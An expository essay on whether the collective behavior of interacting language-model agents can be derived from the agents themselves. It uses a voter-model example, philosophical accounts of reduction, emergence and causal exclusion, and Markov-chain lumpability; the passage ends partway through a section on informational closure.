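# When the behavior of interacting AI agents cannot be read off their components

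## What does it mean that a group's behavior cannot be read off its members?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop, with a prompt that sets its task, a memory of earlier steps and sometimes tools such as a web browser. When one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input, the two form a group. Agents now shop, search for information and post on social media for their users, and they encounter other agents as they do so, as Baumann and Starnini (2026) describe in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*.

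Benchmarks for single models are routine, but the collective behavior of many models remains little explored, according to Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. This gap matters if groups behave differently from their members, as several research teams hold that they do. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes populations of language models with dynamics absent from isolated models, and *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports group-level biases even where single agents have none. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) describe emergent collective behaviors as those that no analysis of agents or environment in isolation can fully explain. Such claims can be read in several ways, ranging from a weak reading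 that is nearly trivial to a strong one that would overturn a good deal of science.

### Four levels of description

We can describe the same group at four levels. The lowest level consists of neurons and features. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is a number that changes with the input. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something recognizable in the text, such as a polite tone. At this level, a description of ten agents lists every activation in ten running copies of a network.

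The next level up is the single agent. A description at this level leaves out the activations and keeps only the agent's policy, which is the probability of each possible output given the agent's context. The context is all the text the model has as input at that moment, including its prompt, its memory and any incoming messages. Ten copies of one model share one policy in this sense, but they can still act differently because their contexts differ.

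An interaction protocol is the set of rules that determine who sees whose output, in what order, and what each agent remembers. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe the whole system with two kinds of function. Each agent *i* has a function *f*ᵢ that turns the information it receives from others and its observations of its surroundings into a new internal state. An exchange function φ uses all the agents' internal states to determine what each agent receives next. Alternating between *f* and φ generates everything the group does.

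The highest level is the population, which is described with macro variables. These are quantities defined on the whole group, such as the share of agents that hold a belief. That share can be calculated from a complete record of what every agent believes, but many different records give the same share. A micro-level description lists the state of every part, while a macro-level description keeps only summary features of the whole. A part might be a neuron in a study of a neural network, or an agent in a study of a debate.

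### Four claims

Someone who says that a group's behavior is not there in its members may be making any of these claims about some property of the group:

- (a) No member has the property.
- (b) Tests of the members in isolation do not predict it.
- (c) It does not follow even from full knowledge of the members together with the interaction rules.
- (d) It does follow, but the derivation does not explain it.

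Claim (a) is the easiest to satisfy. *Emergence*, by the physicist McKenzie (2025), defines emergent properties by this kind of novelty, giving the example that a piece of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not. Such novelty does not rule out reduction. McKenzie cites the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, who showed for four systems that a property can be new at the level of the whole and still follow from the theory of the parts. Which properties count as new is also a matter of taste. *Emergent Properties* (Shalizi, 2025) includes the volume of a gas, since no molecule has it, but McKenzie excludes volume because it is just a sum.

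Claim (b) depends heavily on what counts as isolation. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad gave a demanding version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, in which the properties of the whole do not follow from complete knowledge of the parts "in isolation or in other wholes". On Broad's version, tests of the parts in pairs or in other forms of group must fail as well as solo tests. This matters in practice for language models, because testing an agent largely means choosing the text in its context, and a tester can include other agents in that text or leave them out. An agent whose solo answers are no help in predicting the group's behavior may itself be quite predictable once its context contains the messages it would receive in the group. Either way, testers cannot try every context, since twenty yes-or-no details in a prompt already give more than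 a million combinations.

Surprise at what a group of agents does is poor evidence for claim (b), because it only shows what observers failed to expect. McKenzie distinguishes logical prediction, which means calculating a phenomenon from the parts and their interactions, from historical prediction, which means announcing it before anyone has observed it. Physicists knew the laws that electrons obey but did not foresee superconductivity, and they explained it only after it had been measured.

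Claim (c) is far stronger, and philosophers call it strong emergence. Shalizi, a self-declared reductionist, points out that reductionists have never denied that things interact. A property that follows from the parts and their relations is therefore compatible with reductionism. A property that did not follow would refute universal reductionism, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a case, because a failure to deduce a property shows only that nobody has deduced it yet.

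Under claim (d), a group's behavior can be derived from its members, but the derivation may not explain it. Suppose a program simulates every agent step by step and prints the right outcome. The program has derived the outcome from the parts, but a person who reads the printout may still have no idea why the group ended there or what would have changed the result. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave that name to cases where the outcome can be derived only by simulation. The question from here on is which of the four claims hold for groups of language-model agents, and for which of their behaviors.

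In AI, "emergence" also refers to abilities that appear suddenly as a single model grows. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a well-known case, three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Some such jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, the whole answer is right in about 6% of cases; at 95% per digit, it is right in 81%. Smooth progress on digits then looks like a sudden jump on whole answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore defines this kind of emergence relative to a sequence of models and a chosen observable, and it separates jumps produced by the metric from the formation of a real mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that an ability can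 appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This use of "emergence" compares a model with a smaller or less trained one, whereas the four claims about groups compare a whole with its own parts and can hold for ten copies of a model that never changes. Krakauer and colleagues object to the AI usage because emergence in complexity science requires a new and shorter description of the system and does not have to be abrupt.

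### The copying model

A toy example shows how the four claims differ. Ten identical agents each hold opinion A or opinion B. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of another agent, also chosen at random. Physicists call this the voter model, and *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) reviews it and its many extensions. In the notation of Ferrarotti and colleagues, φ passes one agent's opinion to another, and *f* sets the receiving agent's opinion to match. No agent favors either opinion or weighs evidence.

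When the ten agents interact, they always end up unanimous. If three start with A and seven with B, they all end on A with probability 0.3. Testing each agent separately would wrongly suggest a lasting split of three to seven, because an agent on its own has nobody to copy and never changes its opinion.

Suppose *k* agents hold A. The number of A-holders rises by one if the randomly picked agent holds B, which has probability (10 − *k*)/10, and copies an A-holder, which has probability *k*/9. The number falls by one if the picked agent holds A, with probability *k*/10, and copies a B-holder, with probability (10 − *k*)/9. A rise and a fall therefore each have probability *k*(10 − *k*)/90. With three A-holders, for example, each has probability 21/90, and otherwise the number stays the same. Because a rise and a fall are equally likely at every value of *k*, the average number of A-holders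 over many runs remains 3 at every step.

Every run eventually reaches unanimity. From any mixed state, at most nine copies in the same direction are enough. Such a streak always has some chance of starting, so one eventually occurs, and after it there is no other opinion left to copy. If *p* is the probability that the group ends on A, the final number of A-holders is 10 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which makes 10*p* on average. That average must still be 3, so *p* = 0.3. The process takes about 51 steps on average. Redner derives the general rule that, in homogeneous networks, the chance of ending on an opinion equals its starting share. In large groups where everyone can copy everyone, the time to consensus grows in proportion to the number of agents, if one unit of time gives each agent one turn on average.

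Claim (a) holds for this group. Unanimity is a relation among agents that no agent has alone, and the tendency toward it is not a sum of individual tendencies. William Wimsatt's account of aggregative properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, gives a test for this: a property that is a mere sum stays the same when we take the system apart and regroup its parts. Suppose we split the ten agents into two rooms of five, with all three A-holders in one room, and each agent copies only its roommates. This changes the protocol but not the agents or their policy. The room full of B's stays as it is, so the ten agents never all end on A. The other room ends on A with probability 3/5, and if it does, the ten agents disagree permanently.

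Claim (b) holds if "in isolation" means alone. It fails if the tester can show the agent someone else's opinion, because a few such trials reveal the agent's entire policy, and the 0.3 follows from the policy and the protocol. Consensus in the copying model is therefore not emergent by Broad's standard, since a pair of agents is another whole and its behavior is enough to predict the group's. Language-model agents are harder to predict this way because their responses may change with the number of others in view. But Baumann and Starnini found the same pattern in simulated networks of these agents, where measurements of a single agent predicted the collective outcome once they captured its social context.

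Claim (c) fails, since the calculation used nothing beyond the copying rule and the protocol.

The verdict on claim (d) depends on the derivation, and here two technical terms are useful. A *state* is a full specification of the system at one moment. In the copying model it is the list of ten opinions, for example AAABBBBBBB, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such lists. A *transition matrix* is a table with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, whose entries are the probabilities of going from one to the other. For a copying model with only two agents it looks like this:

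| Now | Next: AA | Next: AB | Next: BA | Next: BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| BA | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table for ten agents has just over a million entries. A computer can work through it and return 0.3, which is a valid derivation from the parts. But that derivation doesn't explain why the answer equals the starting share, or show what would happen with twenty agents. The argument that rises and falls balance does both in a few lines. So claim (d) is true of the table but not of the balancing argument. The claim is therefore hard to defend for any real group, because someone has to argue that no better derivation exists, and having only a simulation does not show that.

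### Uncertainty, intervention and coarse-graining

Researchers mostly use a few quantities from information theory to measure how far a group exceeds its members. One of these, *entropy*, measures uncertainty. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* defines it as the smallest average number of yes-or-no distinctions, or bits, needed to specify a variable's value. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values x. The final opinion of ten copying agents has an entropy of 0.88 bits if three of them start with A, 1 bit if five do, and zero if all ten do.

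*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If two agents each choose an opinion by flipping a separate fair coin, each opinion has one bit of entropy and the pair has two, so the mutual information is zero. If one agent then copies the other, they always agree, so the pair has only one bit of entropy and the mutual information is one bit.

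Mutual information does not determine what would happen if someone intervened. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes the difference between observation and intervention as one between seeing and doing. Just after the two agents' copying step, an observer who sees that one holds A knows that the other does too, but an experimenter who overwrites one agent's opinion with A learns nothing about the other, which at that moment still holds A or B with equal probability. Causal theorists write such an intervention as do(x), and in principle the probabilities under doing and seeing can differ by any amount. Interventions can also greatly affect later outcomes. In the group of ten with three A-holders, switching one B-holder to A at the start raises the chance of ending on A from 0.3 to 0.4. Experimenters can intervene far more easily with language models than with people. Baumann and Starnini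 note that they can describe a social environment to an agent in a prompt, query it as often as needed, and vary one ingredient while keeping the rest fixed.

*Coarse-graining* is a rule that maps many micro-level states onto one macro-level state. Counting A-holders, for example, turns the 1,024 states of the copying model into 11, and the macro state "three A-holders" covers 120 different lists. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, extends the idea to interventions, where setting a group to a macro state means setting it to each of the underlying micro states with equal probability and averaging the effects. Shalizi and Moore observe that lumping every state into one always gives a perfect but useless prediction, that the system will stay in that state. The count of A-holders does much better in the original group, where all ten agents end on A with probability 0.3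 from any of the 120 lists. With the two separate rooms, the count omits which room each A-holder is in. The ten agents can never all end on A if the three A-holders share a room, but they do so with probability 0.08 if the three start out divided two and one.

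## If a group's behavior is computed by its parts, what is left to explain?

A computer running ten agents carries out only the agents' own steps and the rules that pass messages between them. One might conclude that any description of the group as a whole is only a convenient summary. Philosophers have disagreed about this inference for decades, mostly using minds and brains as the example.

### Reduction by bridge laws

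The classic account of reduction comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. On this account, a higher-level science reduces to a lower-level one if its laws follow from the lower-level laws together with *bridge laws*, which link the vocabularies of the two sciences. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, sets out the scheme in formulas:

- a law of the higher-level science: S₁ → S₂
- two bridge laws: S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂
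- a law of the lower-level science: P₁ → P₂

An example is the law that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. One bridge law links temperature to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and the other links pressure to the force of their impacts on the walls. Mechanics connects the two, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, objects that bridge laws often need explaining themselves. A law might state that pain occurs whenever certain nerve fibers fire, without explaining why pain occurs rather than an itch. Even someone who believes that mind and body are separate substances running in parallel could accept such a law. Kim therefore proposes defining the higher-level property by its causal role, finding what fills that role, and explaining how it does so. A gene, for example, is defined as whatever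 transmits traits from parents to offspring. DNA does this, and molecular biology explains how.

A convention among agents fits Kim's procedure well. Roughly, a group has the convention of calling some object "A" if its members call it "A" and keep doing so because the others do. The agents' memories and policies fill this role, and the interaction protocol explains how one agent's usage sustains another's, so no link between the agents and the convention is left unexplained.

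### Many realizations of one kind

The best-known argument against reduction is that one higher-level kind can have many different physical forms, which philosophers call multiple realizability. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) credits the argument to Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor. Putnam stressed that one can build equivalent machines out of practically anything. If any machine can share an organism's psychology, vast numbers of physically different machines can too.

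Fodor's own example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good because people spend the worse coins and keep the better ones. The law applies to monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed checks. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of all of them would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor denies that a statement containing such a list is a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat, but it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

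Reductionists can reply by reducing each realization separately. Endicott's *Species-Specific Properties* traces this strategy to Jaegwon Kim. On this view, pain in general may have no single physical basis, but human pain could still have one. Fodor's argument suggests that a reduction may need to be narrower than a species, since one nervous system might also achieve the same psychological end by different means at different times. This does happen in groups of agents, where every message changes some agent's memory, so the exact state that realizes a convention changes from one round to the next while the convention stays the same.

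Kim also attacks the higher-level kinds themselves. If two realizers have the same causal powers, we have no clear reason to count them as two, and if their powers differ, the kind that covers both is too mixed to appear in scientific laws. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) concluded that multiply realizable psychological kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*.

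The copying model gives a reason to side with McClamrock. The 120 lists of opinions with three A-holders differ causally, because they differ in which agents can change their minds next. But the chance that the number of A-holders will rise is the same for all 120 lists, and so is the chance that it will fall. Realizers can therefore differ in many respects and still be alike in the one respect that a law is about. Fodor makes the same general point when he says that physically different things share indefinitely many properties.

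This answer also leaves the reductionist partly right, because the uniformity follows from the copying rule. Multiple realization rules out equating a group-level kind with a single micro-level kind, but it doesn't rule out explaining the group-level law in terms of the parts. Fodor would accept this, since he thinks the main point of reduction is to show the mechanisms by which events come to obey higher-level laws. A separate, practical problem with local reductions is that an account of how one version of a model sustains a convention may no longer apply once the developer replaces that version.

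### Anderson's one-way street

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) defends the higher-level sciences without questioning reduction. He accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but rejects the "constructionist" converse, that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them.

Anderson's main example is a series of molecules of increasing size. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics do not favor either orientation, and the molecule inverts about 30 billion times a second as the nitrogen atom passes back and forth through the base. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, inverting at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules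 have about 40 atoms, and the ones that living things make all spiral the same way and never invert. The same laws govern every molecule in the series, but the larger ones stay in one of two states that the laws allow equally. Anderson calls this broken symmetry.

Conventions have a similar structure. If ten agents copy one another, and five start with opinion A and five with B, the situation is symmetrical. Over many runs the group ends on each opinion half the time, but in every run all ten agents end up with the same one. Size can matter here too. If agents follow the majority but occasionally make a random error, a group of three will soon switch from one convention to the other, while a group of a thousand may keep the same one for longer than anyone could observe.

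Anderson concluded that analyzing a system into its parts is often fruitful, but that working up from the parts to the system is all but impossible. Software weakens the second claim, because anyone who has the code and the models can build the group and run it. But running the group produces an outcome without the concepts needed to understand it. For example, someone without the concept of a convention would see only a long series of messages in which one word became more common.

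### Strong and weak emergence in software

Philosophers have proposed "a bewildering variety" of accounts of emergence (Wilson, 2024, *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*), many of which are incompatible with each other. For groups of agents, the main division is between strong and weak emergence.

C. D. Broad and other emergentists of the early twentieth century held that nature contains cases of strong emergence, in which even full knowledge of the parts and their interactions is not enough to derive the whole. As Kim reconstructs their view, the parts still fix the whole, so two systems with the same parts in the same arrangement share all their other properties. But the law connecting the arrangement to the emergent property is a brute fact, which people can learn by observing such systems but cannot deduce from the parts.

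The early emergentists gave chemical and biological properties as examples of emergence, but solid-state physics and molecular biology later undermined them. Kim's best remaining candidate is the felt quality of conscious experience. Even if that quality is strongly emergent, it would not support the claim that a group's *behavior* is.

Weak emergence is the much more modest claim that a group's behavior can be derived, but only by simulation. Mark Bedau's definition allows the simulation to use external conditions as well as the rules that govern the parts. For agents, these conditions include anything that enters from outside, such as a web page an agent reads. The copying model is not weakly emergent, because its outcomes can be predicted without a simulation from the argument that rises and falls balance. Other systems may lack such shortcuts, which would make them computationally irreducible.

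We can rule out strong emergence in groups of software agents because their operators can log and rerun every step. Suppose an operator records each agent's context, random draws and outputs during a run, then feeds the contexts one at a time to a copy of the model on a separate machine, with no group present. With the same random draws, the copy produces the same outputs, and the protocol assembles them into the same group history. If the group had a strongly emergent influence on its members, some output would have to differ between the original run and the replay, even though the context was identical. The group cannot have such an influence because it can affect the model only through the context.

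Replaying the calls separately proves more than rerunning the whole group at once. A believer in brute laws would expect an exact duplicate of the group to have the same emergent properties, but separate replay removes the whole and keeps only its parts and their inputs.

In practice, replays can diverge. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, explains that a trained network with fixed weights gives, in theory, the same output for the same input. However, language models usually choose among likely outputs at random, and small rounding differences in the hardware can also alter results. An operator who saves only the starting prompts may therefore get a different history the second time. Saving the intermediate outputs solves most of this problem. The variation also arises inside single model calls, so it is not evidence of an influence from the group. If a person takes part,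 however, the log contains their messages but no way to derive them, so the argument covers only the software.

Havlík argues that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent and do not reduce to the behavior of individual neurons. His evidence is that these networks are nonlinear and extremely sensitive to small changes. These properties make their behavior hard to predict, which fits weak emergence, and Havlík agrees that the networks only appear indeterministic.

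### Kim's exclusion argument

Even if nobody claims strong emergence, one can ask whether a group-level condition ever causes anything. Suppose that most agents in a group call an object "A", and that a newcomer then calls it "A" too. It seems natural to say that the majority caused the newcomer's choice. Kim's exclusion argument, transferred from minds to groups, runs as follows:

1. The micro state fixes the macro condition. Once we know what every agent calls the object, we know whether a majority says "A".
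2. The macro condition is not identical to the micro state, because many other micro states would also have given a majority for "A".
3. The micro state is sufficient for the newcomer's choice, if we include every memory, message and random draw.
4. If a condition is sufficient for an effect, then nothing else that it fixes in this way is also a cause of that effect.
5. Therefore the majority did not cause the newcomer's choice.

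Kim rejects two ways to avoid the conclusion. First, the micro state, the majority and the choice cannot form a chain of causes, because the micro state makes up the majority at the same moment rather than causing it later. Second, the problem remains even if majorities cause only other group-level conditions, such as later majorities. Causing a higher-level condition requires causing the lower-level conditions beneath it, as a sculptor makes a block of marble beautiful by giving it the right shape.

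Kim himself keeps higher-level causes by giving up premise 2 for the particular occasion. If we can define a property by its causal role, then each instance of it is an instance of whatever fills that role, and the two have the same causal powers. Conventions and majorities among agents can be defined this way. So on Kim's view the majority did cause the newcomer's choice, but its causal powers were only those of these particular agents and their messages. This may be all a researcher needs. A philosopher who thinks that the majority was the cause *and the exact micro state was not* has to argue against premise 4.

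### Three replies

Stephen Yablo replies that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. By premise 4, the redness did nothing because the scarlet color was sufficient. But as *Proportionality* (2021) explains, citing the scarlet color fails to convey that Sophie would also have pecked at other shades of red. Yablo holds that citing the redness is at least better and, more strongly, that only the redness was the cause. In the same way, the exact list of who says "A" is too specific a cause of a newcomer's behavior if the newcomer would have followed any majority.

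The weaker of Yablo's two claims is easier to defend. A follower of Kim can agree that redness gives the better explanation and still insist that the scarlet surface alone caused Sophie to peck. Proportionality also does not always favor the coarser description. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, the scarlet color would be the proportional cause.

On James Woodward's interventionist account, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. To test whether the majority affects the newcomer, an experimenter should change enough agents to shift the majority and then see what the newcomer does. Holding every agent fixed while changing the majority cannot show that the majority has no effect, because nobody can make that change. Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) therefore argues that the usual exclusion arguments rest on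 mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed.

This reply faces a problem when different ways of producing the same macro state have different effects. In the copying model with two separate rooms, for example, the effect of setting the number of A-holders to three depends on which rooms they are in, so "set the number to three" does not describe a single intervention. Critics object more generally that any intervention on the majority is also an intervention on the agents, so the experiment cannot distinguish a majority that causes the newcomer's choice from one that merely accompanies the real causes.

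The most exact reply comes from List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. They hold that causes make a difference, and they give two conditions for F to make a difference to G:

- in all relevantly similar situations where F is present, G is present;
- in all relevantly similar situations where F is absent, G is absent.

They illustrate the conditions with a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because the patient would also have recovered with 200 mg. A dose of at least 150 mg made the difference.

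Suppose that seven of nine agents say "A", and that a newcomer always adopts the majority's word. The majority, a higher-level condition, meets both conditions. The exact micro state fails the second, because the newcomer would still say "A" if one of the nine had chosen differently. The difference-maker is therefore the majority rather than the micro state, which reverses the conclusion of the exclusion argument. List and Menzies call this downward exclusion. They prove that it occurs when the higher-level condition makes a difference and the effect would survive some small changes in how that condition is realized.

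They emphasize that the result depends on the system. If Sophie pecks only at scarlet, the lower-level property excludes the higher-level one. Both levels can count as causes if any small change in the realization would remove the effect. Sometimes neither does, as when the newcomer ignores the majority and copies agent 1, who happens to say "A". The majority then fails the first condition, because agent 1 could have been in the minority. The exact micro state fails the second, because a different choice by agent 5 would not have changed the newcomer's choice. The difference-maker is what agent 1 says. So showing that the full micro state is too detailed does not establish that a given macro variable is the cause.

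One weakness of List and Menzies' approach is that its results depend on which situations count as relevantly similar, so two experimenters who compare different alternatives can reach different conclusions. The approach also assumes that causes guarantee their effects, but language models give only probabilities unless the description includes the random draws. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021), finds two problems in their account and offers another version of proportionality, under which higher-level properties can still be causes. Hoel tries to avoid such disputes by comparing levels with a numerical measure of causal strength.

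Kim would answer all three replies by saying that by causation he means one thing *producing* another. List and Menzies respond that nobody has explained what production is. If it is only sufficiency, it allows absurd causes. A man who takes a contraceptive pill does something sufficient for not becoming pregnant, but the pill is not why he doesn't become pregnant. Production is clearer in software, because a model call turns a context into an output. By that standard, a majority produces nothing directly unless a record of it appears in an agent's context.

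### Downward causation without new forces

The protocol can put information about the whole group into each agent's prompt. Suppose that after each round a program counts the answers and adds a line to every agent's prompt stating that 70% of the group chose "A". The agents read the line, and more of them choose "A" in the next round. This is a case of downward causation, in which a condition of the whole affects its parts, and every step is ordinary computation. Without the tally, the influence passes through individual messages, since an agent sees "A" more often when more agents use it.

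This reading avoids paradox because the cause comes before the effect. Kim objects to a whole affecting its parts at the same moment that those parts make it what it is. He finds no special mystery in a whole whose state at one time affects its parts later, as when a bird flies off and takes its cells along. The exclusion argument still applies to such cases, because the earlier micro state was also sufficient for the result. Kim also considers treating the levels as levels of description. Speaking of downward causation then means describing a cause in terms of the group and its effect in terms of single agents, with no additional force involved.

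### Why this convention?

The group level still has two kinds of autonomy. It has explanatory autonomy when a group-level account explains something that the full record of the agents' steps does not explain, or explains only with a lot of irrelevant detail. It has practical autonomy when people can predict or change what the group does using only macro variables. Neither kind requires the group to have causal powers beyond those of its agents.

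How far this autonomy extends depends on the question. Suppose A and B in the copying model are two names for the same object, five agents start with each name, and the group settles on A. Someone asks why the group has this convention. List and Menzies point out that causal claims usually involve a contrast, which speakers often leave unstated. Which answer is better here depends on that contrast.

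The macro conditions at the start can't explain why the group chose A *rather than B*, because they were the same in the runs that ended on B. Only the history of this run can explain that. Suppose that at some step an agent using B copied an agent using A. If the A-user had copied the B-user instead, there would have been two fewer A-users afterward, and the chance of ending on A would have been lower by 0.2. Even so, most of the micro-level detail is irrelevant. The steps matter only because they changed the number of A-users, and once eight agents use A, the chance of ending on A is 0.8 however they got there.

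The group ends up with a convention *rather than a lasting disagreement* because the protocol lets every agent copy every other. The history of a particular run doesn't explain this, since every run ends in unanimity. If the agents had worked in two separate rooms of five, with three A-users in one and two in the other, the rooms would have ended on different names with probability 0.52.

Questions about timing divide in the same way. Ten agents that start evenly split take about 58 steps on average to agree. We have to look at who copied whom to explain why one group took 20 steps instead of 58. The size of the group and the copying rule are what we need to explain why the average is 58 and not about 6,800, as it would be for a hundred agents.

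*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* reports that groups of language models can also favor one name from the start. Suppose 90 of 100 runs from an even start end on A. The agents' shared policy and the protocol must explain why the figure is 90 rather than 50, because the history of any single run cannot. Any one of those 90 runs ended on A rather than B partly because the policy and the protocol made A likely, and partly because its history did not lead the group to B, as the histories of the other ten runs did.

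## When does a coarse description have laws of its own?

People can explain or steer a group through a macro variable only if that variable behaves regularly. In the copying model, the number of A-holders behaves regularly enough that anyone who knows it can calculate the probabilities for the next step without knowing which agents hold A. In other groups, the same number predicts the next step poorly, and probability theory has an exact condition that distinguishes the two cases.

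### Lumpable descriptions

A process is a *Markov chain* if the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state. The copying model is a Markov chain whose states are the 1,024 possible lists of opinions. A coarse-graining groups these lists, the micro states, into macro states. It is *lumpable* if the macro states have their own transition probabilities, meaning that the probability of moving from one macro state to another is the same for every micro state in the first.

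In symbols, let P(x, y) be the probability of going from micro state x to micro state y, and let M and M′ be two macro states. The coarse-graining is lumpable if, for every such pair, the sum

Σ P(x, y), taken over all y in M′,

has the same value for every x in M. That value is the probability of going from M to M′.

In the copying model, the count of A-holders passes this test. When there are *k* A-holders, the count rises by one with probability *k*(10 − *k*)/90 and falls by one with the same probability. The first probability is the sum of the chances of moving to each list with one more A-holder, and the second is the same sum for lists with one fewer. Both depend only on *k*, so they are the same for every list with the same count. The 11 possible counts therefore have their own transition matrix, with 121 entries instead of over a million.

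### One agent with a louder voice

Now suppose that the others pay more attention to agent 1. Whenever one of them looks for someone to copy, it is four times as likely to choose agent 1 as any other particular agent. Agent 1 itself still copies the other nine with equal probability. If three agents hold A, the next step depends on whether agent 1 is among them:

| Three A-holders | Count rises | Count falls | Group ends on A |
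|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 holds A | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Agent 1 holds B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 0.35, for example, is 7/10 × 6/12. The agent picked to copy someone is one of the seven B-holders with probability 7/10. It then copies an A-holder with probability 6/12, because agent 1 has weight 4 and the other two A-holders have weight 1 each, out of a total weight of 12.

The count is no longer lumpable, since two lists with the same count can have different probabilities for the next count. It isn't a Markov chain either, because past counts now help predict the next one even when the current count is known. After a run of quick rises, for instance, agent 1 is more likely to hold A.

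A slightly finer description repairs this. Let *m* be the number of A-holders among the nine ordinary agents, and let *a* be 1 if agent 1 holds A and 0 if it holds B. Then:

- *m* rises with probability (9 − *m*)/10 × (*m* + 4*a*)/12;
- *m* falls with probability *m*/10 × (9 − *m* + 4(1 − *a*))/12;
- agent 1 switches from B to A with probability *m*/90, or from A to B with probability (9 − *m*)/90.

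None of these depends on *which* of the nine hold A, so the pair (*m*, *a*) is lumpable. It has 10 × 2 = 20 states.

The last column of the table comes from a third quantity, the weighted total *m* + 3*a*, whose average stays constant. With agent 1 and two others holding A, for example, *m* rises with probability 0.350 and falls with probability 0.117, while agent 1 switches to B with probability 0.078. The average change is 0.350 − 0.117 − 3 × 0.078, which is zero up to rounding. The total ends at 12 if the agents settle on A and at 0 if they settle on B, so the chance of ending on A is (*m* + 3*a*)/12.

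The weighted total thus gives the exact probability that each option eventually wins, but it is not lumpable. It equals 3 both when three ordinary agents hold A and when only agent 1 does. The group ends on A with probability 1/4 in both cases, but *m* rises at the next step with probability 0.15 in one case and 0.30 in the other. A macro variable can therefore be enough to predict a group's final outcome without being enough to predict its next step.

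### Finding the right variable

The right macro variable here depends on which agents interact. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) represents these interactions as a weighted network, in which ω*ᵢⱼ* is the probability that agents *i* and *j* interact at a given step. *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (2012) connects this network to lumpability. If swapping certain agents leaves all the ω's unchanged, configurations that differ only by such swaps can be grouped into one macro state, and the macro states still form a Markov chain.

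When everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, all ten agents are interchangeable and the count is enough. If agent 1 is singled out, only the other nine are interchangeable. If the agents work in two separate rooms of five, the macro state must record the count in each room, which gives 36 states, or 21 if it does not matter which room is which. If ten agents sit in a ring and copy their neighbors, the swaps are rotations and reflections, which merge the 1,024 lists into 78 classes. In an irregular network there may be no such swaps.

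The method in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) saves a lot of work by finding lumpable descriptions from the network of N agents rather than from the chain of 2ᴺ states. According to the paper, simply adding up the agents' attributes, as opinion counts do, generally does not produce a Markov chain.

Language-model agents are also hard to describe coarsely because their behavior depends on what they remember. Suppose that ten identical agents meet at random, and that each remembers the last three names it heard, in order. With two possible names, each agent has eight possible memories, so the group has 8¹⁰, or about a billion, micro states. Because the agents are interchangeable, a coarse description only needs to record how many have each memory, but that still leaves 19,448 macro states, and real contexts hold far more than three names.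 The share of agents currently using "A" would not usually be enough to predict what the group does next.

However, a protocol can make a simple variable sufficient even when the agents all differ. Suppose that in each round every agent sees only the tally of the previous round's answers and has no other memory. The next tally then depends only on the present one, even if each agent runs a different model. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes the same structure in a Hopfield network, a neural network that stores patterns and retrieves the one most like its present state. Each neuron's input can be calculated from a short list of numbers that measure how similar the present state is to each stored pattern. The next list therefore depends only on the present one, although the neurons are not interchangeable.

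### Three kinds of closure

Lumpability applies to Markov chains. Rosas and colleagues develop a more general framework that also covers processes whose future depends on their past as well as their present state. They take a micro process X, such as the full record of every agent, and a macro process Z computed from it, such as the tally. They define three ways Z can be self-contained.

*Informational closure* concerns prediction. Z is informationally closed if someone who knows the past of Z gains nothing for predicting its future by also learning the past of X. In terms of mutual information,

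I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

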